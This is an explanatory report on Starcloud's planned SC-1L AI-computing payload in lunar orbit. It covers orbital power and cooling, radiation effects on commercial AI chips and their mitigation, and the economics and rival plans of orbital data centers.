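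If Starcloud ran the chip only in sunlight, the payload would need no battery for computing and could still work about 60% of the time. It could also avoid the worst heat by skipping the half hour around noon, when the ground below is hottest. That would leave about 40 minutes of each orbit, split between the periods just after Elytra leaves the Moon's shadow and just before it enters again.

Starcloud-2 could avoid most of this in a dawn-dusk orbit around Earth, which follows the line between day and night and passes through Earth's shadow only briefly, during a few months of the year. Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit about one degree a day, which keeps it aligned with that line as Earth moves around the Sun. The Moon's bulge is too weak to do this for a polar orbit, so the angle between the orbit and the Sun changes throughout the year.

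That change would help Starcloud twice a year if Elytra flew over the poles. When the orbit lines up with the boundary between day and night, a spacecraft at 100 km stays in continuous sunlight for about 38 days, and the ground below it is cool. According to the Harbin study, the infrared reaches a maximum of only about 20 watts per square meter when the orbit follows that boundary exactly. SC-1L could then run continuously with little use of the battery and a radiator of less than a square meter, provided the radiator faced away from the Sun.

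About three months later, the orbit would pass over noon and midnight, with the longest shadows and the hottest ground. A six-month test in a polar orbit would cover both conditions, but a one-month test might cover only the easy one. Starcloud should therefore report the dates of its longest runs as well as their length.

### What Elytra's real orbit could change

Firefly hasn't disclosed Elytra's orbit for this mission, so these calculations assume an altitude of 100 km. The company's mission page gives no altitude, and Spaceflight Now's *Firefly Aerospace aims to deploy first commercial lunar imaging service* reports that in June 2025 Jason Kim was still promising to announce the operating orbit for the earlier flight with Ocula.

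The best hint of Elytra's altitude comes from its telescopes, which Firefly Aerospace says can capture details of 0.2 meters from 50 km. This suggests that Elytra may spend at least some of its time that low. The NASA mapper was designed for the same altitude, where Mastropietro and colleagues calculated an orbit of 113 minutes with up to 48 in shadow. That orbit would be in unbroken sunlight for a total of only 55 days a year, compared with about 77 at 100 km. A radiator facing the ground would also receive about 6% more infrared than at 100 km.

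A much higher orbit is also possible. *Transfers from TLI to Lunar Frozen Orbits*, by Genova, Morrison-Fogel and Levinson-Muth, describes a CLPS mission that will place a relay satellite in an elliptical "frozen" orbit, which keeps nearly the same shape with little propellant. A spacecraft in such an orbit spends most of each revolution far from the Moon. For simplicity, the last row of the table uses a circular orbit at 5,000 km.

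| Orbit | Time for one orbit | Longest shadow | Battery output for 500 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km above Earth | 95 minutes | 36 minutes | 300 Wh |
| 50 km above the Moon | 113 minutes | 48 minutes | 400 Wh |
| 100 km above the Moon | 118 minutes | 46.5 minutes | 390 Wh |
| 5,000 km above the Moon | 13.8 hours | 69 minutes | 570 Wh |

At 5,000 km, the battery would need to deliver more energy during each pass through shadow, but it would have over 12 hours to recharge. The Moon would fill so little of the view that a radiator could face it directly and absorb less than 80 watts per square meter. Cooling would be easier than in low Earth orbit. But the telescopes would resolve details of only 20 meters at that distance, instead of 0.2 meters, so Firefly has a strong commercial reason to keep Elytra low.

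An orbit over lower latitudes would not have the long periods of sunlight. At 100 km, a spacecraft gets unbroken sunlight only when the Sun is at least about 71 degrees from the plane of its orbit, and the Sun never comes close to that angle for an orbit tilted 40 degrees to the Moon's equator. Elytra could deliver Blue Ghost from such an orbit to the Gruithuisen Domes, which lie at about 36 degrees north. But Ocula would then miss the poles, where many of the planned landings are, so a polar orbit looks more likely.

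Earth will also sometimes block the Sun, whichever orbit Firefly chooses. The Moon will pass completely through Earth's shadow in June and December 2029, when SC-1L may be in orbit, and each time Elytra could lose most of its sunlight for several hours. Running a 500-watt payload for three hours would take 1,500 watt-hours, nearly four times what it needs during an ordinary pass through the Moon's shadow. Firefly will probably switch SC-1L off and save the battery for Elytra's heaters and radio.

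## What will radiation do to the chip?

Between solar storms, a chip in lunar orbit absorbs about a tenth of the radiation that Google expects for AI satellites near Earth. Over a six-month test, SC-1L would probably have few errors and almost no wear. The serious dangers are rarer. A single heavy nucleus could short-circuit the chip, and a solar storm as strong as that of August 1972 could damage its memory within days.

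### Wear, wrong answers and short circuits

Space radiation consists mostly of fast protons, electrons and heavier atomic nuclei. When they pass through a chip, they knock electrons loose from its atoms. Some of this charge stays in the chip's insulating layers, and as it builds up, transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers call the accumulated exposure the total ionizing dose and measure it in rads, each equal to 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram. About 400 rad kills half the people who receive it without treatment, but many ordinary chips tolerate thousands. An AI program would run normally for most of the time the dose was building up. Then memory errors would become frequent, and eventually the chip would stop working.

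A single particle can also flip one bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without damaging the chip. How much this matters depends on the bit. Many AI models store their numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 in this format changes it to 0.504, a negligible change. Flipping the top bit of its exponent, the part that sets the size of the number, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1 into infinity, which can make every later calculation meaningless. Models that use 8-bit whole numbers are safer, because one flip can change a value by at most 128, about half the range.

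*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) simulates bit flips in a language model's stored numbers and lists incoherent text, shifts in meaning and sudden stops among the possible results. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) adds that a model's vulnerability depends on its design, its size and the difficulty of the task. Plausible wrong answers are worse than nonsense because they are harder to notice, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) says a flipped bit can change a result "without visible warning".

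On SC-1L, a bit flipped by radiation might cause the detection model to report a spacecraft that isn't there. An error in a single picture would do little harm, since tracking software compares many pictures. But if the flip changes one of the model's stored numbers, it affects every picture until the computer reloads the model.

If the particle hits a control circuit instead, the computer may freeze or restart. Engineers call this a functional interrupt, and a reset usually fixes it. Other parts of the computer can fail this way too. *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025) examines failures caused by protons in commercial chips running Linux, the operating system on most AI servers.

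The most dangerous single-particle effect is a latch-up, in which the particle switches on an unintended path between the chip's power supply and ground. Current keeps flowing until something cuts the power, and the heat can destroy the chip. *AstroPix* (2025), a paper on a sensor for gamma-ray telescopes, calls the result "runaway power draws". *Deep Space Radiation Probe (DSRP)* (Lung, 2025) reports that the first small satellite from Taiwan's National Central University developed a critical fault after a latch-up 22 days into its flight.

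Modern processors run much of their logic at less than one volt, which is often too little to sustain a latch-up, but some of their other circuits use higher voltages. Researchers have studied latch-up in 7-nanometer chips, the generation before the H100's. *Effects of radiation on the Laser Interferometer Lunar Antenna (LILA)* (2026), a study of a proposed gravitational-wave detector on the Moon, cites that work.

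### Near Earth and at the Moon

Earth's magnetic field deflects many particles from deep space, but it also traps others in the Van Allen belts. *The legacy of the IXPE instrument and prospects for the next generation* (2025) describes an inner belt of mostly protons and an outer belt of mostly electrons. Together they extend from a few hundred to tens of thousands of kilometers from Earth. The inner belt comes closest to the ground over South America and the South Atlantic, a region known as the South Atlantic Anomaly. Operators of some satellites switch off high-voltage equipment whenever the satellites cross this region.

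Starcloud-1 crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly several times a day, so most of its radiation should come in short, predictable bursts. Starcloud could pause the GPU for those minutes. That wouldn't work at the Moon, which has no radiation belts or global magnetic field. A chip there is exposed to a steady flow of cosmic rays from outside the solar system and occasional storms of protons from the Sun.

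The Moon does provide some shelter by blocking part of the sky. If R is its radius and h is the spacecraft's altitude, the blocked share is

½ × (1 − √(1 − (R ÷ (R + h))²)),

or about 34% at 100 km and 38% at 50 km. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter measured the benefit with CRaTER, an instrument for studying cosmic rays that also contains a small dosimeter. Mazur, Crain and colleagues (2011), in *New measurements of total ionizing dose in the lunar environment*, found that the dose rate at 50 km was about 30% lower than in open space. The drop is probably smaller than 38% partly because cosmic rays knock new particles out of the lunar ground.

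The same paper gives a total of 12.2 rad for the first 333 days, or 13.4 rad a year. This period was near the minimum of the Sun's 11-year activity cycle, when cosmic rays are strongest because the Sun's magnetic field blocks fewer of them. A follow-up by Mazur, Zeitlin and colleagues (2015), *Update on Radiation Dose From Galactic and Solar Protons at the Moon*, reported that the cosmic-ray dose rate had halved as solar activity rose. The dosimeter's total after 5.5 years was about 70 rad, including the dose from several solar storms.

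The two papers give different figures for the dosimeter's shielding. The first puts the thinnest side at about 3.3 mm of aluminum, and the second gives an equivalent of 4.4 grams per square centimeter, which is about 16 mm. This matters little for cosmic rays, most of which pass easily through either thickness, but a great deal for solar protons. If SC-1L has 16 mm of aluminum around it and the Sun behaves as it did then, the payload can expect

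70 rad ÷ 5.5 years × 0.5 years ≈ 6 rad

in a six-month test, or 64 rad in five years.

A severe solar storm could raise the dose far above those figures. The largest storm the dosimeter recorded, on March 7, 2012, added about 10 rad. Mazur and colleagues calculate that a repeat of the August 1972 storm would have added several thousand rad. NASA had required the orbiter's designers to assume about 4,600 rad behind 2.5 mm of aluminum in the first year, nearly 400 times what the dosimeter measured.

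Such a storm could occur during SC-1L's likely dates. *Performance and radiation damage mitigation strategy for silicon photomultipliers* (2025) places mid-2026 to mid-2029 in the declining part of the current solar maximum. The 1972 storm also came in the declining years of its cycle.

Elytra has to cross the Van Allen belts to reach the Moon. If it circles Earth three and a half times, as Firefly plans for Mission 2, it may cross them about seven times. The dose depends heavily on how long a spacecraft stays there. For a space telescope leaving Earth under low-thrust electric propulsion, *Low Thrust Electric Propulsion Mission Concepts For a 3-Meter Class Space Telescope* (2026) estimates 159 rad behind 5 mm of aluminum but only 19 rad behind 10 mm. A second radiation model gives 73 and 31 rad for the same thicknesses. *The START mission* (2026) describes a small satellite that would spend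 much longer in the belts, where 2.2 mm of aluminum wouldn't keep the dose below its design limit of 80,000 rad.

Elytra's path is more like the telescope's, so the crossing could easily give SC-1L a higher radiation dose than six months in lunar orbit would. Firefly can reduce the other risks by leaving the payload off until it reaches lunar orbit, because an unpowered chip can't latch up or make calculation errors.

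A radiation probe on ispace's Resilience lander, which launched on the same rocket as the first Blue Ghost in January 2025, took more recent measurements. The probe sat on the outside of the lander with very little shielding and worked for over 97% of the five-month mission. *Measurements of deep space radiation aboard the ispace RESILIENCE lunar lander* reports that the dose rate rose in Earth's radiation belts and during solar storms, but bits flipped throughout the mission, which suggests that cosmic rays were the main cause. Errors are therefore likely on SC-1L even when the Sun is quiet.

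### What a proton beam did to Google's AI chip

The best public evidence of how radiation affects a large AI chip comes from Google, which tested its Trillium TPU for Project Suncatcher, a proposal for AI satellites near Earth. A TPU is Google's alternative to a GPU. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as the first published for such a device.

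The team placed a working TPU and its server in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt (MeV) protons at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran at full power while the beam struck it from below. Some programs tested the memory, others tested the arithmetic units, and one ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Google estimates that the chip would receive 150 rad a year in its planned orbit behind 10 mm of aluminum. At its lowest setting, about 2 rad a minute, the beam delivered that dose in 75 minutes.

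The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities after a cumulative dose of 2,000 rad, more than twice the 750 rad expected over a five-year mission. Everything else tested kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose, though only one chip received that much.

Errors appeared much sooner. The transformer produced a silent error, a wrong result without a warning, about once every 17 rad. The memory had an error it could detect but not correct about once every 44 rad. The supporting computer is more likely to stop the work than the TPU, which crashed only once every 5,000 rad. The server's processor crashed once every 450 rad, and its ordinary memory caused a crash once every 400.

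Dividing the dose by these figures gives a first estimate for other places. The table assumes that one chip and its server run continuously, and that a repeat of the August 1972 storm would deliver 3,000 rad.

| | Google's planned Earth orbit, one year | Quiet lunar orbit, one year | March 2012 storm | August 1972 storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 150 rad | 13 rad | 10 rad | 3,000 rad |
| Silent errors | 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 180 |
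| Uncorrectable memory errors | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70 |
| Server crashes | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 14 |

Counting particles instead of dose gives almost the same answer for quiet lunar orbit. *HEP-like 1550 nm wide-field pixelated optical receiver for inter-satellite laser links* (2026) estimates a cosmic-ray flow of 4.7 particles per square centimeter per second in open space at solar minimum. At 100 km, the Moon blocks about a third of them, leaving 3.1. Google's results imply that each TPU has a sensitive area of about 7.5 billionths of a square centimeter for silent errors, so the yearly number is

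3.1 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 0.7.

About a million cosmic rays would pass through a chip the size of an H100 every day, but the protons among them would almost never change a result.

Heavier nuclei are the main reason to distrust these low numbers. At the same speed, a particle deposits energy in proportion to the square of its electric charge, so an iron nucleus deposits 26² = 676 times as much as a proton. Google's beam contained only protons, which sometimes knock a silicon atom hard enough to imitate a heavier particle but can't reproduce the worst cosmic rays. START's designers want parts that survive particles depositing up to 37 MeV per milligram per square centimeter, more than twice what a proton usually produces by hitting silicon. The rate of silent errors at the Moon could be several times the one in the table, and the table gives no indication of the latch-up rate.

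Some smaller AI chips have been tested with heavy ions. EdgeCortix, a chip company, says NASA tested its SAKURA-II at a Texas A&M cyclotron and found no destructive events and few temporary ones, according to I-Connect007. The company considers the chip suitable for lunar missions. The result is encouraging for a payload that uses a modest processor, but latch-up depends on each chip's layout, so it doesn't show how an H100 or even a Jetson would perform.

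There is less evidence on NVIDIA's hardware. *Space AI* (2025) mentions a dose test in which the Jetson Nano, an older and much smaller module than those in the Ocula comparison, kept working with reduced performance. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an August 2022 experiment in which the Aerospace Corporation used the same module to test four solid-state drives in a proton beam. One drive failed permanently. The Western Digital drives froze a tenth as often as the other brands, and the team expected one Western Digital model to freeze about once every two years at 500 km. Turning the computer off and on again restored it.

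### What protection costs

Protecting a commercial chip is more practical for Starcloud than using one designed for space. A space chip would avoid many of these problems, but it would leave Starcloud with little AI computing to demonstrate. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) concludes that radiation-hardened chips are too expensive for the job, slower than commercial chips, and several manufacturing generations behind them.

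Error-correcting memory is the protection that adds the least overhead. A common scheme uses an eighth more memory to add eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. The computer also has to scan its memory regularly and repair errors before a second bit flips in the same group. Data center GPUs already include error correction, but it mainly protects stored data. In Google's test, most silent errors came from the processor's logic and small on-chip memories, where the checks on the main memory couldn't catch them.

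Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers can reveal radiation-induced errors, and a third run shows which answer is probably right. This takes two or three times the computing and energy. SC-1L could spare that for ordinary object detection, but a large language model would run at half its usual speed or less.

Running the model twice won't reveal a bit flip in its stored numbers, because both runs use the same wrong number and produce the same result. The computer can detect these flips by regularly calculating a checksum, a short code derived from the stored model's data, and comparing it with the original file's checksum. Language models also don't always give identical answers in normal use, so to compare runs, Starcloud would need to use settings that make the results repeatable.

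Engineers handle crashes with a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts the computer if the software stops sending it a signal. A watchdog is cheap, and each crash loses a few minutes of work. Protection against latch-up has to act much faster, cutting the power as soon as the current rises above normal. This works less well for a GPU, because its normal power use can jump by hundreds of watts when a job starts, which can hide a small short circuit. Separate current limits for each part of the board would help, but they would add more components that can fail.

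*High-End Space Electronics* (2025) describes another approach, which surrounds the electronics with particle detectors and turns off the power when a dangerous particle passes through. The detectors add mass, and every false alarm interrupts the computer.

Long jobs such as training also need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work so far. A standard rule gives the best time between them:

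√(2 × time to save × average time between crashes).

Google's results suggest that a server in its planned Earth orbit would crash every 17 months. At that rate, if saving a checkpoint takes one minute, saving one every 20 hours is enough and would take less than 0.1% of the computer's time. At the Moon, the planned shutdowns for heat and power would probably force Starcloud to save more often than radiation would.

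If SC-1L's box measures 30 by 30 by 10 cm, it has 0.3 square meters of surface, and 10 mm of aluminum shielding around it would weigh about 8 kg. The optical receiver paper estimates that its detector needs 4 grams of shielding per square centimeter to keep a margin against a solar event at the 90–95% statistical severity level, and at least 7 grams at the 99% level. The same shielding around SC-1L's box would weigh 12 kg and at least 21 kg, respectively.

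Even that would barely reduce cosmic rays. A 67 MeV proton can travel through about 18 mm of aluminum, but a 1,000 MeV cosmic-ray proton can travel through about 1.5 meters. Thick metal can also increase the radiation reaching the chip, because particles that hit the metal produce new ones. *Radiation Shielding Evaluation Payload* (2025) recommends layered materials, because plastics produce fewer of these particles but take up more room. Starcloud would probably use its mass best by carrying enough shielding for an ordinary solar storm and planning to switch the chip off during an extreme one. Switching it off would prevent latch-up and wrong answers but not most of the wear.

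None of these measures covers every fault, so *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends using several together and dividing the work into short tasks that can restart. SC-1L's likely job is well suited to this because if the computer loses one picture, another arrives a second later.

### What one chip could measure

Starcloud-1 flies inside Earth's magnetic field and never passes near the poles, so it is shielded from most solar storms and many heavy nuclei. SC-1L could show how a commercial AI chip responds to both kinds of radiation. Its errors should occur at random in quiet times and increase during a storm, while Starcloud-1's should cluster over the South Atlantic. If the lunar errors are much more frequent than the table's estimate, heavy nuclei would be the first possible cause to check.

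Starcloud needs to know the dose as well as the number of errors to make that comparison. The dosimeter in CRaTER weighs 20 grams and uses about a quarter of a watt, so a similar one would add almost nothing to SC-1L's mass or power use. Neither company has announced one for this flight.

The harder problem is that one chip produces very few errors. At the quiet-time rate in the table, SC-1L would average 0.4 silent errors in six months of continuous work, with a two-in-three chance of having none. If it ran for only ten minutes in each orbit, the expected number would fall to about 0.03, and an error-free record would provide almost no information about the error rate.

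Latch-up is worse, because a single event could end the test. When something happens zero times, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the expected number was below about three. Six months without a latch-up would therefore rule out only a rate higher than

3 ÷ 0.5 years = 6 a year,

which would be disastrous for a data center. To show that fewer than 1% of chips latch up each year, Starcloud would need about 300 chip-years without one, such as 300 chips for a year. A failure would also be hard to interpret. If the chip died, engineers might not be able to tell whether a cosmic ray, a broken solder joint or a faulty power supply was responsible.

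Starcloud can get more data from the flight by counting corrected memory errors, which should be much more common than uncorrectable ones. The H100 has about 640 billion bits of memory, each of which can register a particle strike. Google couldn't count corrected errors reliably because its memory's firmware reported them only above a fixed threshold, so Starcloud should check how a chip reports them before choosing it. When idle, SC-1L could also run calculations with known answers to check for errors, if Elytra has power to spare.

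## Does the mission bring large AI data centers in orbit closer?

SC-1L would bring Starcloud's large orbital data centers only slightly closer. Starcloud wants to run AI for customers on Earth at a lower cost than data centers on the ground. That will take much cheaper launches and satellites with far more power per kilogram than any the company has built. SC-1L is a single computer orbiting the Moon, so it would test neither. The flight is more relevant to the smaller business Starcloud expects to build first, processing data for other spacecraft.

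### Starcloud's plan

Johnston described the plan to SpaceNews in spring 2026. Each of the 88,000 satellites would weigh three tons and generate 200 kilowatts, for a total of

88,000 × 200 kW = 17.6 million kW,

or 17.6 gigawatts, which Johnston rounds up to about 20. One satellite could power fewer than two of today's AI server racks, at about 120 kilowatts each.

The FCC accepted Starcloud's application for 88,000 satellites for filing on March 13, 2026, as ISS Tracker reported, but had not approved it by late November. *Waiver Requests*, part of the application, gives altitudes of 600 to 850 km. Lasers would carry nearly all the data, with radio as a backup. Starcloud asks the FCC to waive a bond of up to $5 million and the usual deadlines for deploying half the satellites within six years and the rest within nine. In return, Starcloud would give up protection from other operators' interference.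 If the FCC agrees, Starcloud could hold a license for all 88,000 satellites without having to launch many of them.

Starcloud also tells the FCC that it has $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud companies. Such letters usually don't commit anyone to buy. Johnston says Crusoe has signed an agreement for 10 gigawatts from the early 2030s, which would use more than half of the constellation. The whole constellation would weigh 264,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $132 billion at $500 per kg, the price below which Johnston expects to compete with data centers on Earth.

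Starcloud has raised about $450 million, most of it in 2026. In March, Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised the company, announced a $170 million round led by the investment firms Benchmark and EQT Ventures at a valuation of $1.1 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026) described the company's goal at the time as a 5-gigawatt data center. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026).

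Starcloud's valuation doubled in less than five months, although the company launched no new satellite in that time. StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026) lists NVIDIA and Cisco's investment arm among the new backers. NVIDIA is also working with Starcloud on its Space-1 Vera Rubin Module and would profit from selling it chips, so its investment is weaker evidence for the plan than investment from a company that has nothing to sell to Starcloud.

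Starcloud also reached an unfunded technology agreement with NASA in June 2026. Under such agreements, each side usually pays its own costs, and NASA contributes expertise or access to test facilities. Starcloud may get useful engineering help, but the agreement doesn't commit NASA to buying computing.

### Rival constellations

At least five other companies have announced plans for data centers in low Earth orbit, and SpaceX's plan is by far the largest. According to FCC (2026), SpaceX applied on January 30 for up to one million satellites. The agency approved them on November 25 under the name Starmind. Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the agency had approved no other company's orbital data centers as of that date.

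| Company and project | Satellites | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | FCC approved on November 25 |
| Orbital | 100,000 | Applied in mid-2026, not approved |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 | FCC accepted for filing in March, not approved |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Applied in March, not approved |
| Cowboy, Stampede | Up to 20,000 | Applied in 2026, not approved |
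| Google, Project Suncatcher | 81 in the design it studied | Research project, announced November 2025 |

The figures for the smaller American plans come from Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* and ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. In Google's design, by contrast, 81 satellites would fly in a cluster about 2 km across, close enough for very fast laser links, and work together as one large computer. When Google announced the project, it planned to launch two test satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. If they fly on time, they will produce results well before SC-1L does.

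SpaceX's license allows a slow rollout. The company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 meters, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says will take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the license, but the gap between the launches needed and those approved is large enough to matter regardless. The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable, so its approval is not evidence that they are.

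Starcloud would face a similar shortage. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes that Starship will carry about 200 tonnes per launch. At that rate, Starcloud needs

264,000 tonnes ÷ 200 tonnes = 1,320 launches,

or nine years of every Starship launch now approved or cleared. Satellites of this kind last about five years, so keeping the constellation at full size would take another 264 launches a year. SpaceX would be selling those launches to a direct competitor while needing thousands for itself.

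### Why put a data center in orbit?

Sunlight is the main attraction of putting data centers in orbit. With no clouds or air to weaken the light, a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit collects perhaps five to seven times as much energy as the same panel in a sunny place on the ground. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" as the basis of its system. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

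Energy is a small part of a data center's cost, though. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a 1-gigawatt AI data center on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy. Over five years, energy is therefore about 5 to 8% of the total. Moving to orbit would save less than that on energy, because building and launching the solar panels also costs money.

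The better argument for orbital data centers is that they could save time. Permitting and building data centers and energy projects on Earth can take up to five years, according to Starcloud's March announcement (talkSatellite, *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1bn Valuation*). *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that American data centers will need 17 to 46 gigawatts more power on average in 2028 than in 2023. Grid operators may struggle to connect that much in time. An AI company with billions of dollars of chips waiting for electricity might pay extra to switch them on a year earlier.

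Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), of the research organization Forethought, argue in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* that companies can already avoid the grid by installing their own gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries. Gas turbines have waiting lists too, but manufacturers can expand production. The researchers therefore compare orbit with off-grid power on Earth, which costs more than grid power but is available sooner.

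Building a data center in orbit isn't yet faster than building one on the ground. Johnston expects Starship to start carrying commercial customers' satellites in 2029 or 2030. A company that began a five-year project on the ground in late 2026 would finish in 2031, perhaps before Starcloud had launched a tenth of its constellation. The argument that orbit is faster gets stronger in the 2030s if waits for grid connections grow and Starship flies often.

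### The cost of 1 kilowatt

A simple comparison between launch and electricity shows how far prices have to fall. Suppose a satellite produces 50 watts for each kilogram of its mass, so that 1 kilowatt requires 20 kg in orbit. At $1,500 per kg, which Parrack and Moorhouse give as roughly today's launch cost, and at $200 per kg, a common hope for Starship, the launch costs

20 kg × $1,500 = $30,000 or 20 kg × $200 = $4,000.

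On the ground, running 1 kilowatt for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs

43,800 hours × $0.08 ≈ $3,500.

Launch and electricity cost the same at about $175 per kg.

Few customers can buy a launch for $1,500 per kg today. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) calculates a price of about $3,175 per kg from Falcon 9's list price for a full rocket, while small customers sharing a rocket pay $7,000, up from $5,000 in 2019. Space Daily's *In July 2026, Cambridge economist Alessio Terzi and colleagues published the largest* (2026) describes a study of 4,400 rockets flown since 1960. The study estimates a cost of $3,868 per kg in 2025 and projects $273 by 2040. The table applies these prices to the 50-watt assumption and to Starcloud's design, which needs only 15 kg per kilowatt (three tons for 200 kilowatts).

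| Launch price per kg | Where the price comes from | 1 kW at 20 kg | 1 kW at 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | Shared Falcon 9, 2026 | $140,000 | $105,000 |
| $3,175 | Whole Falcon 9, list price | $63,500 | $47,600 |
| $1,500 | Parrack and Moorhouse, present day | $30,000 | $22,500 |
| $500 | Johnston's threshold | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $273 | Terzi's projection for 2040 | $5,460 | $4,100 |
| $200 | Hoped-for Starship price | $4,000 | $3,000 |

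The mass per kilowatt is as uncertain as the launch price. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates about 20 kg per kilowatt for SpaceX's newer Starlink internet satellites, which is the basis for assuming 50 watts per kilogram. But it derives their power from the size of their solar panels, and it also finds that their radiators look two to three times too small for that much heat, so the real mass per kilowatt may well be higher.

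Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. In his main example, the solar panels and radiators alone weigh 29 kg per kilowatt, almost twice what Starcloud has allowed for the entire satellite. Starcloud-2, at 450 kg and 8 kilowatts, will weigh about 56 kg per kilowatt, which Starcloud has to cut by nearly three quarters to meet its allowance. Some of that reduction should come with size, because a larger satellite doesn't need a proportionally larger computer or set of thrusters.

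The simple comparison leaves out large costs on both sides. The owner of an orbital data center also has to pay to build and operate the satellite, connect it to users, insure it and replace it when it fails. A data center on Earth needs a building, backup power, a grid connection and cooling, which also uses electricity. The chips cost about the same in either place.

Turyshev puts the ground facility at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the chips. If it lasts 15 years, a five-year share comes to roughly $3,300 to $13,300. Adding electricity gives $6,800 to $16,800. For the satellite, suppose launch costs $200 per kg, construction costs $500 per kg without the chips, and a tenth of the fleet fails each year. Turyshev's formula raises the cost of useful computing by 27% for those failures, so the satellite costs

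20 kg × ($200 + $500) × 1.27 ≈ $17,800 per kilowatt.

That is slightly more than even the most expensive ground facility. With Starcloud's 15 kg, the figure is $13,300, which would be lower than at some expensive sites but higher than at the cheap ones. These estimates leave out interest, which would add more to the ground facility's cost because the facility takes longer to pay off, and communications, which would add to the satellite's cost.

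Johnston's claim that Starcloud can compete once launch falls below about $500 per kg looks optimistic on the same assumptions. Starcloud would have to build its satellites for less than about $380 per kg to match the most expensive ground facility. Most satellites cost thousands of dollars per kg, though a new car costs around $25 per kg, so mass production could in principle bring the cost down far enough. Starcloud has previously used a launch price of only $30 per kg, according to Canales.

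### What the published studies find

Google's 2025 paper on Suncatcher reached a result close to the simple comparison. Google expected launch prices to fall to around $200 per kg by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a satellite would cost roughly as much per kilowatt each year as a data center on Earth spends on energy. This result leaves out most costs other than launch and energy.

Parrack and Moorhouse find that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kg, and would be cheaper than every current source on Earth at about $50 per kg. Those thresholds are plausible, since at 20 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost about 11 cents and 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, respectively, over five years. They think orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but doubt that the centers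 will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

Turyshev is less optimistic than Parrack and Moorhouse, mostly because he assumes heavier satellites and counts the cost of building them. He calculates that at 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kg. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that space data centers are technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost.

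The studies agree that data centers in orbit are too expensive at today's launch prices, but they disagree about when that will change. SC-1L won't help settle the question, because Starcloud is buying a place on Firefly's spacecraft at an undisclosed price.

### Cooling, repair and aging chips

Cooling is probably not a fatal problem, though critics often call it one. Parrack and Moorhouse call it "surprisingly manageable" and think it could be cheaper than on Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* also finds passive cooling plausible for a 100-kilowatt satellite.

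The difficulty is making a large radiator light and cheap. In Turyshev's example, each megawatt requires 2,500 square meters of radiator, so one of Starcloud's 200-kilowatt satellites would need about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court. Johnston says that for each watt of heat it sheds, Starcloud-2's folding radiator has about a tenth of the mass and a hundredth of the cost of the International Space Station's.

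Repair is a more serious problem. On Earth, a technician can replace a failed chip in minutes. In orbit, the failed chip's share of the solar panels and radiators also goes to waste unless another chip can use it. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that an operator might need about 38% more supporting hardware over five years to compensate. Musk has promised satellites with "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". That may be true of each satellite, but the operator still has to replace a fifth of the fleet every year.

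Sending people to make repairs would be economical only for very large data centers. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 0.3 to 1 gigawatt in low Earth orbit and several gigawatts near the Moon, where transport and radiation protection cost more. A lunar data center could have human help sooner if housing and transport were already funded for a nearby base. Robots might also replace parts, but designing the satellites for this would add mass.

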